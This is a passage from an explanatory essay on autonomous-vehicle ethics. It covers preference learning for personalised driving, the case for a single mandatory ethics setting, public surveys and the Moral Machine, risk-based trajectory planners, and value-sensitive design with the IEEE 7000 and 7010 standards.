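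The car has to use these probabilities to choose a single manoeuvre. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once a robot in their game has finished learning, it does best by acting on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. In the example, the average weight after both answers is about 6.7, so the car waits for a gap. If she had chosen to stay behind in the second question, the average would have been about 16.6 and the car would have stayed behind. If she had chosen to squeeze past in the first question, the average would have dropped to 1.6 and the car would have squeezed past.

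This avoids some of the trouble with the knob, because the user only has to compare two drives, which can involve everyday trade-offs between time, comfort and risk. The software can also focus on the questions that matter for her. But when she watches two overtaking manoeuvres, she can see how close the car comes to the cyclist but can't see that one manoeuvre carries a risk of five in a billion. Her answers may therefore reflect her feelings about closeness more than how she weighs the danger.

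The method has worked well in simulations, where researchers know the users' true values. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gave simulated users a set of weights on five features: staying on the road, keeping to the lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Her algorithm, which constructs its own questions, got closer to the true weights than one that chose questions at random or one that picked them from a ready-made list.

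Real people have no true weights to compare the results with. Sadigh asked each participant 10 questions, starting from a reference set of weights, and then had them rate the resulting driving, which they preferred to driving based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can personalise a car. Sadigh attributes this to the limited features and the simulator. It's also possible that people mostly want the same things from a car, at least where safety is concerned. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, found that users differed widely on how strictly to keep to the centre of the lane and how far to stay from the edge of the road, but hardly at all on speed and avoiding collisions. If that holds more generally, there is a stronger case for letting each user choose her place in the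 lane than for letting her have her own *w*.

### Recent personalised cars

Later systems rely less on formal questions and more on what users do or say during the drive. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Porsche engineers, describes a driving function that controls only the car's speed. It uses map data to slow down for curves and lower speed limits. Drivers often override it when nothing is wrong, because they want to go a little faster or brake a little later. The team's software treats each override as feedback about that stretch of road.

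People tend to react late and then overdo it, so the system adjusts the driver's pedal inputs rather than simply replaying them. It starts the speed change up to three seconds earlier, averages the driver's speed with the function's own and smooths the result. This becomes the default on the next drive, when the driver can correct it again.

The team tested it on 43 regular users of driver assistance, who drove a 4.5-kilometre country road in a simulator, first with the standard function and then with the learning one. The share of driving time with an override in effect fell from 55 to 23 percent, and average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Because everyone drove the two versions in that order, practice may explain some of the gain. The team also recruited the participants from inside the organisation. The software learned from accidental pedal presses too, and drivers found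 the effects irritating to undo. Several people preferred the learned speeds but still rated the standard version higher overall, because the dashboard didn't explain why the car was going faster or slower than the number it displayed.

Other researchers use language models so that passengers can talk to the car. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) describes real-world trials in which participants took each trip twice, once with a standard controller and once with a system that adjusted the driving to what they said. When they gave direct instructions, they took over the controls on 5.56 percent of trips with the new system and 19.44 percent with the standard one. With indirect remarks, which the system had to interpret, the figures were 8.33 and 36.11 percent. *LLM4AD* (2024) reports the same results and adds a test of a memory module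 with three participants. The takeover rate was 6.67 percent with the memory module, 24.44 percent without it and 44.44 percent for the standard car.

These differences are large, but the numbers of takeovers behind them are probably small, since the first four percentages are exactly what 2, 7, 3 and 13 takeovers in 36 trips would give. A passenger who doesn't take over may be content, or may not mind enough to bother.

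*Drive My Way* (2026) combines a driver's long-term habits with requests made on the spot. Its software learns a profile of their preferences, and an instruction shifts the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort. For example, an aggressive instruction raises the weight on efficiency and the preferred speed. This resembles Russell's reading of "fetch some coffee", except that the designers decide beforehand which weights an instruction should move.

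*STAGE* (2026) combines learning with manual control. The software learns from comparisons between pairs of drives to place driving styles on a continuous scale, and the user then enters a number on that scale. To save people the work of comparing drives, the designers also wrote rules that do it for them. The numbers correspond to recognisable ways of driving, but the designers' opinions partly determine what counts as more or less aggressive.

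*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) scores several learning methods on how closely the car's driving style matches a particular driver's. Its own method scored 0.71, plain imitation and preference learning both scored 0.68, and inverse reinforcement learning came last with 0.66. Fifty people also compared the personalised car with a baseline on two routes, and 76 percent preferred it on one and 72 percent on the other. The ranking is weaker evidence against inverse reinforcement learning than it looks, because a score for resemblance rewards copying and would penalise any method that corrected the driver's mistakes.

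### Whether the car copies its user's faults

Many drivers speed, follow too closely or brake too late, and a car that drives like its owner will do the same. The owner may not even want it to drive that way. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 15 students drove through traffic situations in a simulator. On a later day they rode as passengers in four simulated cars: an aggressive one, a defensive one, one that replayed another participant's driving and one that replayed their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

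Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation, and on the whole they wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did. They didn't realise this. In each situation at least 80 percent chose the car they thought drove most like them, but between 46 and 67 percent were wrong about which car that was. One participant, watching a replay of their own driving, remarked that the car had left more room than they probably would have.

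This study is weak evidence, because it tested only fifteen students in a simulator that doesn't move, and they could choose only from the styles on offer. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers preferred a car that drove like them, and two, including this one, in which drivers preferred a more defensive car. Even so, it would be rash to assume that people want a car to drive the way they do.

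Supporters of learning can reply that this counts against copying a driver's movements, which is different from inferring her goals. Bıyık (2021) describes a car that matches its user's demonstrations until it meets an aggressive driver, unlike anyone in those demonstrations, and has an accident. A car that had inferred that its user wanted to arrive safely could have done something she never showed it. Software can even learn to do better than the best demonstration it is given. Quanta Magazine reports that Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin gave robots demonstrations ranked from worse to better, and the software looks for what becomes more common as they improve. Asking passengers to compare drives helps for a similar reason, since a passenger can prefer a smoother drive than she could manage herself.

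The reply is sound but incomplete, because the software still has to distinguish faults from preferences. A driver who passes a cyclist closely may be in a hurry or may have misjudged the gap. In a milder example from the Porsche study, the standard function never exceeds the speed limit, but the learning version could if the driver had pressed the accelerator there before. Suppose she drives at 80 km/h in a 70 zone. The software averages the two speeds and, before smoothing, sets 75 for the next drive. If she accelerates to 80 again, it moves to 77.5, and so on towards 80. The averaging corrects for an accidental press of the accelerator, but it cannot correct for a habit of speeding, which may be what she wants.

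Designers can limit what the car learns. In *RESPOND* (2025), the user corrects the car's proposed action, for example by telling it to accelerate, and the software stores the correction as a personal rule. These rules take priority only while the software estimates the risk at below 0.75. Russell would go further and give no weight to preferences such as sadism and envy, and he told Quanta Magazine that programmers could probably turn down harmful preferences. In both cases, someone other than the user decides when her preferences stop counting, and the car can't learn those limits from her behaviour.

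## The view that one public setting should bind every car

If someone other than the user has to decide when her preferences stop counting, the public is an obvious candidate. On this view, the law would require every car to have the same ethics setting, which owners couldn't change. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend such a setting by appealing to self-interest. They argue that people end up less safe when they are free to choose cars that put them first.

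### How self-protection can make everyone less safe

Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of student slides on their paper, gives the core example. Three people are travelling in two cars, and each is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. A crash is about to kill everyone in one of the cars. Suppose chance decides which car's passengers die if both cars protect their own. Two people then die half the time and one dies the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone always dies, so the average is 1. Nobody knows beforehand who will be travelling alone, so each person's chance of dying is one in two if the cars protect their own passengers and one in three if a mandatory setting makes them minimise deaths.

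But an owner does better still if everyone else's car minimises deaths and hers doesn't. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović recounts Gogoll and Müller's prediction that owners who had chosen to minimise deaths would notice selfish owners taking advantage of them and switch to selfish settings too, until "nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number". This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none were.

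In an invented case, two car owners, Johanna and Ben, each drive to work alone, and each walks a child to school along the other's route. Each car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an emergency in which it must either hit a wall, killing its owner, or hit the other owner and child, killing both. The table gives the expected deaths per million years, first in Johanna's household and then in Ben's.

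| | Ben's car minimises deaths | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimises deaths** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Johanna's car protects Johanna** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Ben chooses, Johanna's household expects one death fewer if her car is set to protect her (0 instead of 1 if Ben's car is not set to protect him, and 2 instead of 3 if it is). The same is true for Ben, so both choose self-protection, and each household expects 2 deaths instead of the 1 it would expect if neither had. Neither owner can fix this alone, because switching back would raise their own household's expected deaths from 2 to 3. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose one setting on every car, which they summarize as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

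The result depends on more people being on the pavement than in the car. If Johanna and Ben walked without the children, each household would expect one death whether both cars minimised deaths or both protected their owners (assuming a coin toss when the numbers are equal), so the rule would save nobody. The result also depends on the two owners being on foot and in the car equally often. Someone who drives everywhere alone and never walks would be safer without the rule, while someone who can't drive would only benefit from it. So the claim that the rule is in everybody's interest is too strong, although it may hold for most people over a lifetime.

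The table also assumes that the setting doesn't affect how many emergencies there are. Sell (2023) supports a mandatory setting in the master's thesis *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, but warns that people may exploit cars they know will swerve, even by playing chicken with them. In Sell's version of that game, two drivers get 8 points each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 10. A driver facing a selfish opponent therefore does better by giving way, so selfishness is no longer always the best choice, which weakens the case for making the setting mandatory.

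Finally, the table includes no charge for choosing self-protection. That setting always spares Johanna's household one death per million years, which is worth $11.60 a year at the $11.6 million that American regulators used as the value of a statistical life. If she and Ben valued their lives at that rate, an insurance surcharge of $12 a year on that setting would be enough to make both choose the other one. Like a law, a surcharge could therefore resolve the dilemma.

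### What people say they want

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people feel the incentive that the payoff table describes. Between June and November 2015 they ran six online surveys of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each participant 25 cents. They excluded people who failed an attention check, typically about a tenth of each sample.

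| Survey | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral than killing the pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Sacrificing the passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, when a family member might be riding along | Median likelihood of 19 out of 100 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects passengers |
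| 4 | 267 | Sharing out 100 points among algorithms, including one that kills the passenger to save ten | It got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Making such sacrifices a legal requirement | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without such a law | Median likelihood of 21 with the law, 59 without |

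The third and fourth surveys fit Gogoll and Müller's account well. People admire cars that minimise deaths and would like their neighbours to have them, but are less keen to buy one themselves. The last two surveys count against the proposed remedy, since most people don't want the law and say they would be far less likely to buy a car that complied with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a mandatory setting could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying cars that might eliminate up to 90 percent of accidents. As a rough illustration, if the median ratings in the sixth survey were market shares (which they aren't), unregulated cars would have 59 percent of the market and regulated cars 21 percent. Of every 100 deaths that human drivers would otherwise cause, about 47 would remain with unregulated cars: 41 from the remaining human drivers, plus a tenth of the other 59. With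 regulated cars, 79 would remain even if those cars never killed anybody. A better rule for rare dilemmas would save very few lives compared with replacing human drivers.

Supporters of the mandatory setting can reply that the sixth survey asked people to picture themselves inside the car, alone or with family, and never on the pavement, so they weighed only half of the payoff table. People who hail a driverless taxi aren't buying a car and may not ask about its setting. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last. More generally, answers to such dilemmas may also reveal little about anyone's values. Still, a government planning to impose a setting in the public's name would have to address the opposition of most people surveyed.

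### From votes to a decision rule

The same three researchers came up with the idea for the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pairs of crashes and asked which one a driverless car should choose. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, which varied the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. Some of the possible victims were pets. The Moral Machine experiment (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

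Across the world, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but they differed on how much each preference should count. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of East Asian and Islamic countries, for example, and people in poorer countries were more willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. A single worldwide setting would therefore override some national majorities, while a separate setting for each country would make cars change priorities at the border.

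Some researchers have tried to turn the answers into something a car could use. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) describes one approach, which estimates how much value each respondent implicitly places on, for example, saving a younger person over an older one, and then combines the estimates into a distribution for a whole region. Noothigattu and colleagues instead used social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. They wanted their rule to be stable, which means roughly that removing a losing option doesn't change the winner. They also wanted it to have swap-dominance efficiency, which means roughly that it doesn't pick an option when the voters' rankings clearly favour a different one.

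The overtaking example shows why the method of combining votes matters. Suppose three voters would set *w*, the weight on the cyclist's risk, at 1, 4 and 20. The first wants the car to squeeze past, the second wants it to wait for a gap, and the third wants it to stay behind. Waiting beats either alternative by two votes to one, and the average weight of 8.3 also makes the car wait. If the second voter switches to 1, a majority vote makes the car squeeze past, but the average, now 7.3, still makes it wait. A majority vote doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels, while an average lets one person with an extreme view shift the result a long way. Somebody has to choose between the two methods before the public can choose a setting, and that choice matters a good deal to cyclists, who are outnumbered by drivers in most places.

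### Writing a public setting into the car

If the public settled on some principles, someone would still have to turn them into code. The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues, which supplied the cost formula for the overtaking example, is a detailed attempt to do this. It calculates every road user's risk under each candidate trajectory, sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, and picks the one with the lowest cost from the highest level available. If no trajectory stays within the maximum acceptable risk, the planner chooses by risk alone, leaving out comfort and progress.

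To estimate how badly a collision would hurt someone, the planner first works out how abruptly it would change that person's velocity:

change in A's velocity = B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass) × speed of B relative to A

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 36 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is doing 18 km/h and weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle. The cyclist's velocity jumps by about 17 km/h and the car's drops by about 1 km/h. The planner converts each change in velocity into a harm score between 0 and 1, using S-shaped curves that the team fitted to American records of serious injuries. One curve is for pedestrians and cyclists, and another is for people in vehicles. The team deliberately left out age, sex and other personal characteristics, so this planner could not favour the young as the Moral Machine's respondents did.

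The penalty for a trajectory's risk then combines four principles. The Bayes principle favours the lowest average risk, and the equality principle favours the smallest differences in risk between people. The maximin principle concerns the worst injury anyone could suffer, however improbable. The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger.

The invented figures below show how these can differ when a car overtakes a cyclist while another car approaches. Risks are in millionths.

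| | Pass close to the cyclist | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to passenger / cyclist / oncoming driver | 1 / 8 / 1 | 4 / 3 / 4 |
| Bayes: average risk | **3.33** | 3.67 |
| Equality: average difference between two people | 4.67 | **0.67** |
| Maximin: worst possible harm | **0.6** | 0.9 |
| Bayes, if the oncoming driver's risk counts half | 3.17 | **3.00** |

Passing close gives the lowest average risk but puts most of it on the cyclist. The equality principle therefore favours passing wide, while maximin favours passing close, because a head-on crash would be worse than hitting the cyclist. If the oncoming driver is speeding and the planner counts his risk at half because he is partly responsible, passing wide also has the lower average risk. Road users can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule or because they had more room to avoid the crash, like a driver who runs into the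 car ahead. The planner also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle, because its mass makes it dangerous. The discount for responsibility never reaches 100 percent, so everyone's risk always counts to some extent.

Kirchmair and Paulo's comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), criticises the planner. By Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, it argues that the team took some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain situations. The table supports the second point. People weigh conflicting principles all the time, so this isn't a fatal flaw, but it makes the planner's moral choices depend mostly on the weights, and the team doesn't say what those should be. It used equal weights in its tests purely as an example. Even equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. The maximin term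 leaves out probability, so a harm of 0.9 would far outweigh risks of a few millionths. The team raises the harm to a power to shrink it, but squaring 0.9 only brings it down to 0.81. Choosing that power is another value judgement for the public, along with setting the weights, the discounts for responsibility and the maximum acceptable risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one and a standard one that ignores risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The ethical planner kept its own passengers about as safe as the selfish one did and put other people at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm done in the simulated crashes broadly confirmed this pattern, but the total harm to other road users was similar under the two planners. The team attributes this partly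 to inaccurate risk estimates and partly to the small number of crashes. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the comparison. TUM (2023), the team's university, said it would next test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. If the car overtakes a slower vehicle through the driver's blind spot and then cuts in, it may correctly judge the move to be safe because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout. But the other driver has had no warning and may swerve or brake. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side. That seems unfair, since its harm formula gives the cyclist a far larger jolt than the car. Their objection about blind spots is sound, though. In their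 simulations, a car that considered everyone's point of view merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose another way to encode public morality, the Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each person also has a valence, a weight based on how much priority the public thinks that kind of person should get. Being the car's passenger can be one reason for priority, because people would reject a car that gave them none, but it is never the only consideration. Evans and colleagues note that a German government commission forbids distinctions by age, sex or physical condition, which would leave valences based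 on little beyond categories such as cyclist or pedestrian.

Under the theory, the car can't add up different people's claims. This protects an individual from being overridden by the combined claims of a larger group, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of tracking public opinion. In the second survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, few people approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

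In *Modelling Societal Preferences for Automated Vehicle Behaviour with Ethical Goal Functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues estimated the weights directly from people's choices rather than starting with principles. They asked 89 Dutch university students to choose between written scenarios that differed in six respects: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality, environmental harm and "fair innings", the idea that people who have had less of a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to be saved. They then fitted a statistical model much like the formula for learning from comparisons, except that it produces one set of weights for everybody. Including psychological harm improves on a score like NAVSIM's, because the car could then count the fright it gives a cyclist by passing close.

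The model correctly predicted 63.8 percent of the choices that the team had held back for testing. If each question offered two options, guessing would get 50 percent right, so the model did better than chance. It was still wrong more than a third of the time, perhaps because the students disagreed with one another, answered inconsistently or cared about things that weren't on the list. Disagreement would be the hardest of these problems for a public setting, since no single set of weights can represent people who want different things. Gros and colleagues suggest updating the weights continually as the public and other interested groups respond to how cars behave. That would help with changes in opinion, though the study surveyed only 89 students at Dutch universities, a very small sample of society.

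### Whether the majority's preferences are ethics

Even a perfect poll of the whole population would show only what people prefer. Kim and colleagues argue that concluding from this what a car ought to do requires a moral premise, and that designers who leave it out commit the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deriving an "ought" from an "is". The word "values" makes this easy to overlook, because it can mean either what people want or what is right. Kim and colleagues reject the most obvious premise to add, that machines should reflect the preferences we observe, because people often cheat and whole societies have approved of slavery.

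They apply this to the Moral Machine. Suppose people in some country care less about the lives of an ethnic minority. A car that faithfully followed their votes would be racist. The designers can reply that they never asked about race, but leaving it out was an ethical decision that the voters didn't make. The result is then neither an accurate picture of the country's preferences nor a set of preferences that anyone has justified. Kim and colleagues would begin with principles that don't come from polls, and use observation to check whether an action satisfies them. One of their principles is generalisation, which requires, roughly, that a person's reason for acting would still make sense if everyone acted on it. Johanna's reason for choosing self-protection seems to fail that test. She chooses it to be safer, but if every owner did the same for that reason, they would all be less safe.

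A defender of the public setting can accept the logical point and still deny that it settles who should decide. Philosophers disagree about principles too, and Kim and colleagues themselves say that experts' moral intuitions are not much different from other people's. Meanwhile, cars will have some setting. Kirchmair and Paulo conclude in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that "we the people have to decide" (quoted in *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's 2025 review of the book). On this reading, a vote gives people who disagree a fair reason to put up with the same setting, as elections do with taxes, even though it doesn't show that the setting is morally correct. That seems right, but elections take place within limits that protect minorities, and a car's setting would need such limits too. The Moral Machine's designers set one by leaving out race, and the planner's designers set a stricter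 one by leaving out age and sex.

Bracanović argues that a majority vote can't justify a mandatory setting, because the setting takes a life-or-death decision away from the person whose life is at stake and uses whoever is sacrificed as a mere means to save others. He also thinks a mandatory setting could do harm by frightening people. He compares it with the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random for doctors to kill, so that each person's organs can save two or more patients. The lottery would save more people than it killed, but everyone would live in terror of being picked. Bracanović proposes that cars have no rules for choosing one life over another.

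The comparison with the lottery fits well when a car swerves into a lone bystander to save three people, because she was in no danger until the car turned. It fits Johanna's case less well, because she is already in danger when her car steers into the wall, and the rule that makes it do so also halves the number of deaths her household should expect. Leaving out the ethics setting wouldn't remove the problem. The car would no longer trade one certain death for another, but it would still have to divide a small risk between people every time it overtook a cyclist, and a planner without an explicit weight for the cyclist would still have an implicit one.

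### Public limits with some choice for the user

One proposal combines public and personal settings. The law would prescribe a default for every car, and users could change it within limits. The proposal draws on choice architecture, the study of how the presentation of options affects what people choose. People often stick with a default, so most cars would keep the public setting.

Defaults alone wouldn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, however. Johanna still gains by switching to self-protection, and the owners most likely to change the setting are those who care most about protecting themselves. The solution therefore has to come from limits on what users can choose. The law could let users change the setting only to take more of the risk themselves. It could also let someone like Millar's passenger, who would rather hit the wall than a deer, make that choice if she were alone in the car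 and endangered nobody else.

The maximum acceptable risk in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues could serve as a public limit, with users choosing among the options it allows. They want society to agree on the planner's parameters, but they also say it is important to leave room for user choice. In the overtaking example, a public limit of three billionths rules out squeezing past, which carries a risk of five billionths. Within that limit, the car waits for a gap and passes wide if the user sets *w* at 1, and stays behind until the road widens if the user sets it at 20.

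A critic can object that the first user still exposes the cyclist to five times as much risk as the second (one billionth against 0.2 billionths). A defender can reply that any traffic law leaves some freedom of this kind, since two drivers can both obey the speed limit and still give cyclists very different amounts of room. This reply works if the limit on risk is low enough that cyclists could reasonably accept anything below it. If the public sets the limit at six billionths because most voters drive, the hurried user can squeeze past the cyclist again.

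## The view that values should enter through design and be judged by wellbeing

Before an owner uses the dial to pick *w* or a parliament caps the risk to a cyclist, engineers have already decided what counts as harm, what the cabin sensors record and whose opinion to ask. Havens wants companies to build values in during this design stage, and to show afterwards that people live better as a result. The IEEE initiative he directed set out this programme in *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE's biographical page *John C. Havens* gives the subtitle as *A Vision for Prioritizing Human Well-being with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*.

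In his interview with Conn, Havens uses "safety" to mean much more than avoiding crashes. He counts it as a safety failure if a car misreads a passenger's medical condition or passes her health data to the wrong people, even if it never hits anyone. He also includes harm to mental health, such as when a virtual reality headset shows its wearer depressing posts at a bad moment. He holds whole companies responsible, because engineers often receive finished blueprints and can only build them, blow the whistle or quit.

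He considers verification very important. Two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still go through a checklist together. One might produce a certificate covering items 1 to 10, and the other might ask about items 11 to 15. To verify benefit, he suggests that a company choose, say, ten measures that go beyond GDP, from a source such as the OECD's Better Life Index, and try to raise them. If they rise, the company can point to them as what it meant by benefit.

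Naming the measures in advance stops a company from picking flattering ones later, but a rise in the figures wouldn't show that the cars caused it. Life satisfaction in a city also depends on wages, rents and illness, so the company would need to compare it with a similar city without the cars. The Better Life Index covers eleven topics, and the OECD lets each visitor to its website decide how much each one counts. If driverless cars gave commuters more free time but frightened people out of cycling, two visitors could look at the same figures and disagree about whether the cars had helped.

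### The two IEEE standards

IEEE 7000-2021 covers the design process. The international standards bodies adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. It has five main parts, and the table shows how each applies to a hypothetical car that overtakes cyclists.

| What the company does | For a car that overtakes cyclists |
|---|---|
| Describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect | Lists the roads, the passengers, the cyclists and the drivers behind |
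| Elicits these people's values and puts them in order of priority | Learns that cyclists want to feel safe and passengers want to arrive on time, and ranks the first above the second |
| Turns the values into requirements | Requires 1.5 metres of clearance |
| Designs the system to reduce the risk of breaking them | Allows for sensors that misjudge the width of a trailer |
| Keeps the process open to scrutiny throughout | Records who asked for 1.5 metres, and why |

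IEEE 7010-2020 is a recommended practice for assessing how a product affects wellbeing. The company first works out whom the product affects and how. It then chooses indicators, plans the data collection, collects and analyses the data, uses the results to improve the product, and repeats the cycle. A car company could survey passengers and local cyclists before launch and again six months later. The first survey would supply the baseline needed for Havens's ten measures.

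Both standards are voluntary, and neither sets a value for *w*. A company could follow IEEE 7000 carefully and still sell a car that passes closer to cyclists than its rival's does. The standards do offer a procedure, which the industry had said it lacked. In *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) recall that in 2016 the American road safety regulator asked companies for a voluntary letter on fifteen aspects of their automated cars, including how they had handled conflicts between values. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that they had no engineering method for handling such conflicts, and the regulator dropped the item a year later.

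### The three investigations

Value sensitive design is older than either standard. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it at the University of Washington from around 1990, at first for information systems. Designers who use it consider both direct stakeholders, who use the product, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. According to *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, designers also distinguish the stakeholders' values from their own and from those the technology explicitly supports. For example, NAVSIM's comfort term supports the passenger's comfort but not the cyclist's.

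Value sensitive design consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat until the results fit together. *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) explains how these would apply to autoELF, a driverless family car meant to carry children and elderly people on their own. The car is part of a research project run by institutes from eight German universities, with six industrial partners.

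One planned function monitors passengers' health. In the conceptual investigation, the designers consider who is affected and which values are at stake, and notice that monitoring passengers to protect their health may invade their privacy. In the empirical investigation, they use surveys or interviews to find out whether passengers worry about privacy and how much it matters to them compared with their health. If passengers object to the car storing their data, the designers write a requirement that an engineer can implement: the system shall delete passengers' health data after the ride.

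In the technical investigation, the designers examine which sensors and ways of processing data would satisfy both values. If some passengers care more about privacy and others more about their health, the car can leave the monitor off and ask each new user whether to turn it on. If no available technology satisfies both values, the designers change what the car is supposed to offer. Once they have a prototype, they ask users again.

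When Graubohm and colleagues published their plan, they had begun only the conceptual part for the car's interior, using their own design team. They say a car meant for sale would need outside experts. Even so, listing stakeholders changed their view of who the users were. They separated the passengers from the relatives who would plan and supervise the trips, and added the control-room operators who would step in when something went wrong. Separating passengers from relatives matters for the health monitor, because a daughter may want it on while her elderly father wants it off.

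### From a pedestrian crossing to a planner

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, used the method to design a speed controller for a pedestrian crossing that the car's sensors can't fully see. They started from three values that human drivers balance (safety, legality and mobility) and expected the public to judge automated cars by similar ones. They tested the controller in real time on an experimental car on a closed course.

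The controller is a partially observable Markov decision process, a way of choosing actions when something important is hidden. As sensor data come in, the software updates its estimate of the probability that someone is crossing and picks the acceleration with the best expected result. A reward function defines which result is best, so the three values have to be expressed as numbers.

A separate paper on the same kind of crossing, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), gives an example of such numbers. It simulates a two-lane road on the Stanford campus where a large stationary vehicle blocks the view of the crossing. At each step, the software sets the car's speed to between 0 and 100 percent of the desired speed, in multiples of ten. The software gains 100 points when the car reaches the end of the road, loses 50 if the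 car keeps moving while someone is crossing, loses 5 if the car goes faster than 6 metres per second when it can't see anyone crossing, and scores zero otherwise.

The 100 points stand for mobility. The 50-point penalty for failing to yield covers legality, since the law requires the car to yield, and much of safety. The 5-point penalty discourages speeding past a blind spot. There is no separate penalty for hitting someone. The penalty for failing to yield applies at every step, so a car that keeps moving for three steps while someone crosses loses more than it gains by arriving. The software also starts by assuming a 50% chance that someone is there, so moving on the first step has an expected loss of 25 points, while standing still loses none because there is no penalty for delay.

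In the simulation, the car drove too cautiously. When a pedestrian was hidden behind the stationary vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 metres per second and crept forward until it was too close to steer around the vehicle. The immediate cause was that the steering software plans a shorter distance ahead at low speed, so it found no way round. A simpler controller, which slowed in proportion to how much of the view was blocked, got past but then sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian. When the pedestrian stood in plain view, Thornton's controller only just got around the vehicle, but stopped at the crossing.

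Thornton calls the results preliminary and wants a better model of what the sensors reveal. Safety outweighed mobility so completely because of how three round numbers, a starting guess and a steering program interacted. Nobody had decided on that ranking, and the designer discovered it by running the simulation. Excessive caution can cause problems for pedestrians too. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) points out that they may take advantage of a car that always gives way, or be confused by it.

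Value sensitive design is iterative, and Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), reports a second version of the crossing controller. It also links kinds of ethical theory to kinds of mathematics. Duties become rules the car must obey, and consequences become costs it can trade against one another. Ideas about good character help set how much weight to give avoiding obstacles, obeying traffic law and keeping to the planned path. The choice between a rule and a cost matters when something blocks a road with a double yellow line. If the line is an absolute rule, the car waits until the obstruction is gone. If crossing the line only adds a cost, the car goes round when the way is clear.

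More recent work on hidden crossings tries to get the numbers from people's judgement. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) add rewards to recorded driving data so that software can learn from the data, and adjust the safety part of the reward to the risks visible in each scene.

### What happened when engineers tried the method

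Jason Millar, who would let users choose their car's ethics, worked with Thornton and others on a version of value sensitive design that engineers could use without studying philosophy. They tried it in seven workshops, five at a large, unnamed technology firm. They then ran a four-hour study with 16 people from companies in the automated vehicle industry, most of them engineers.

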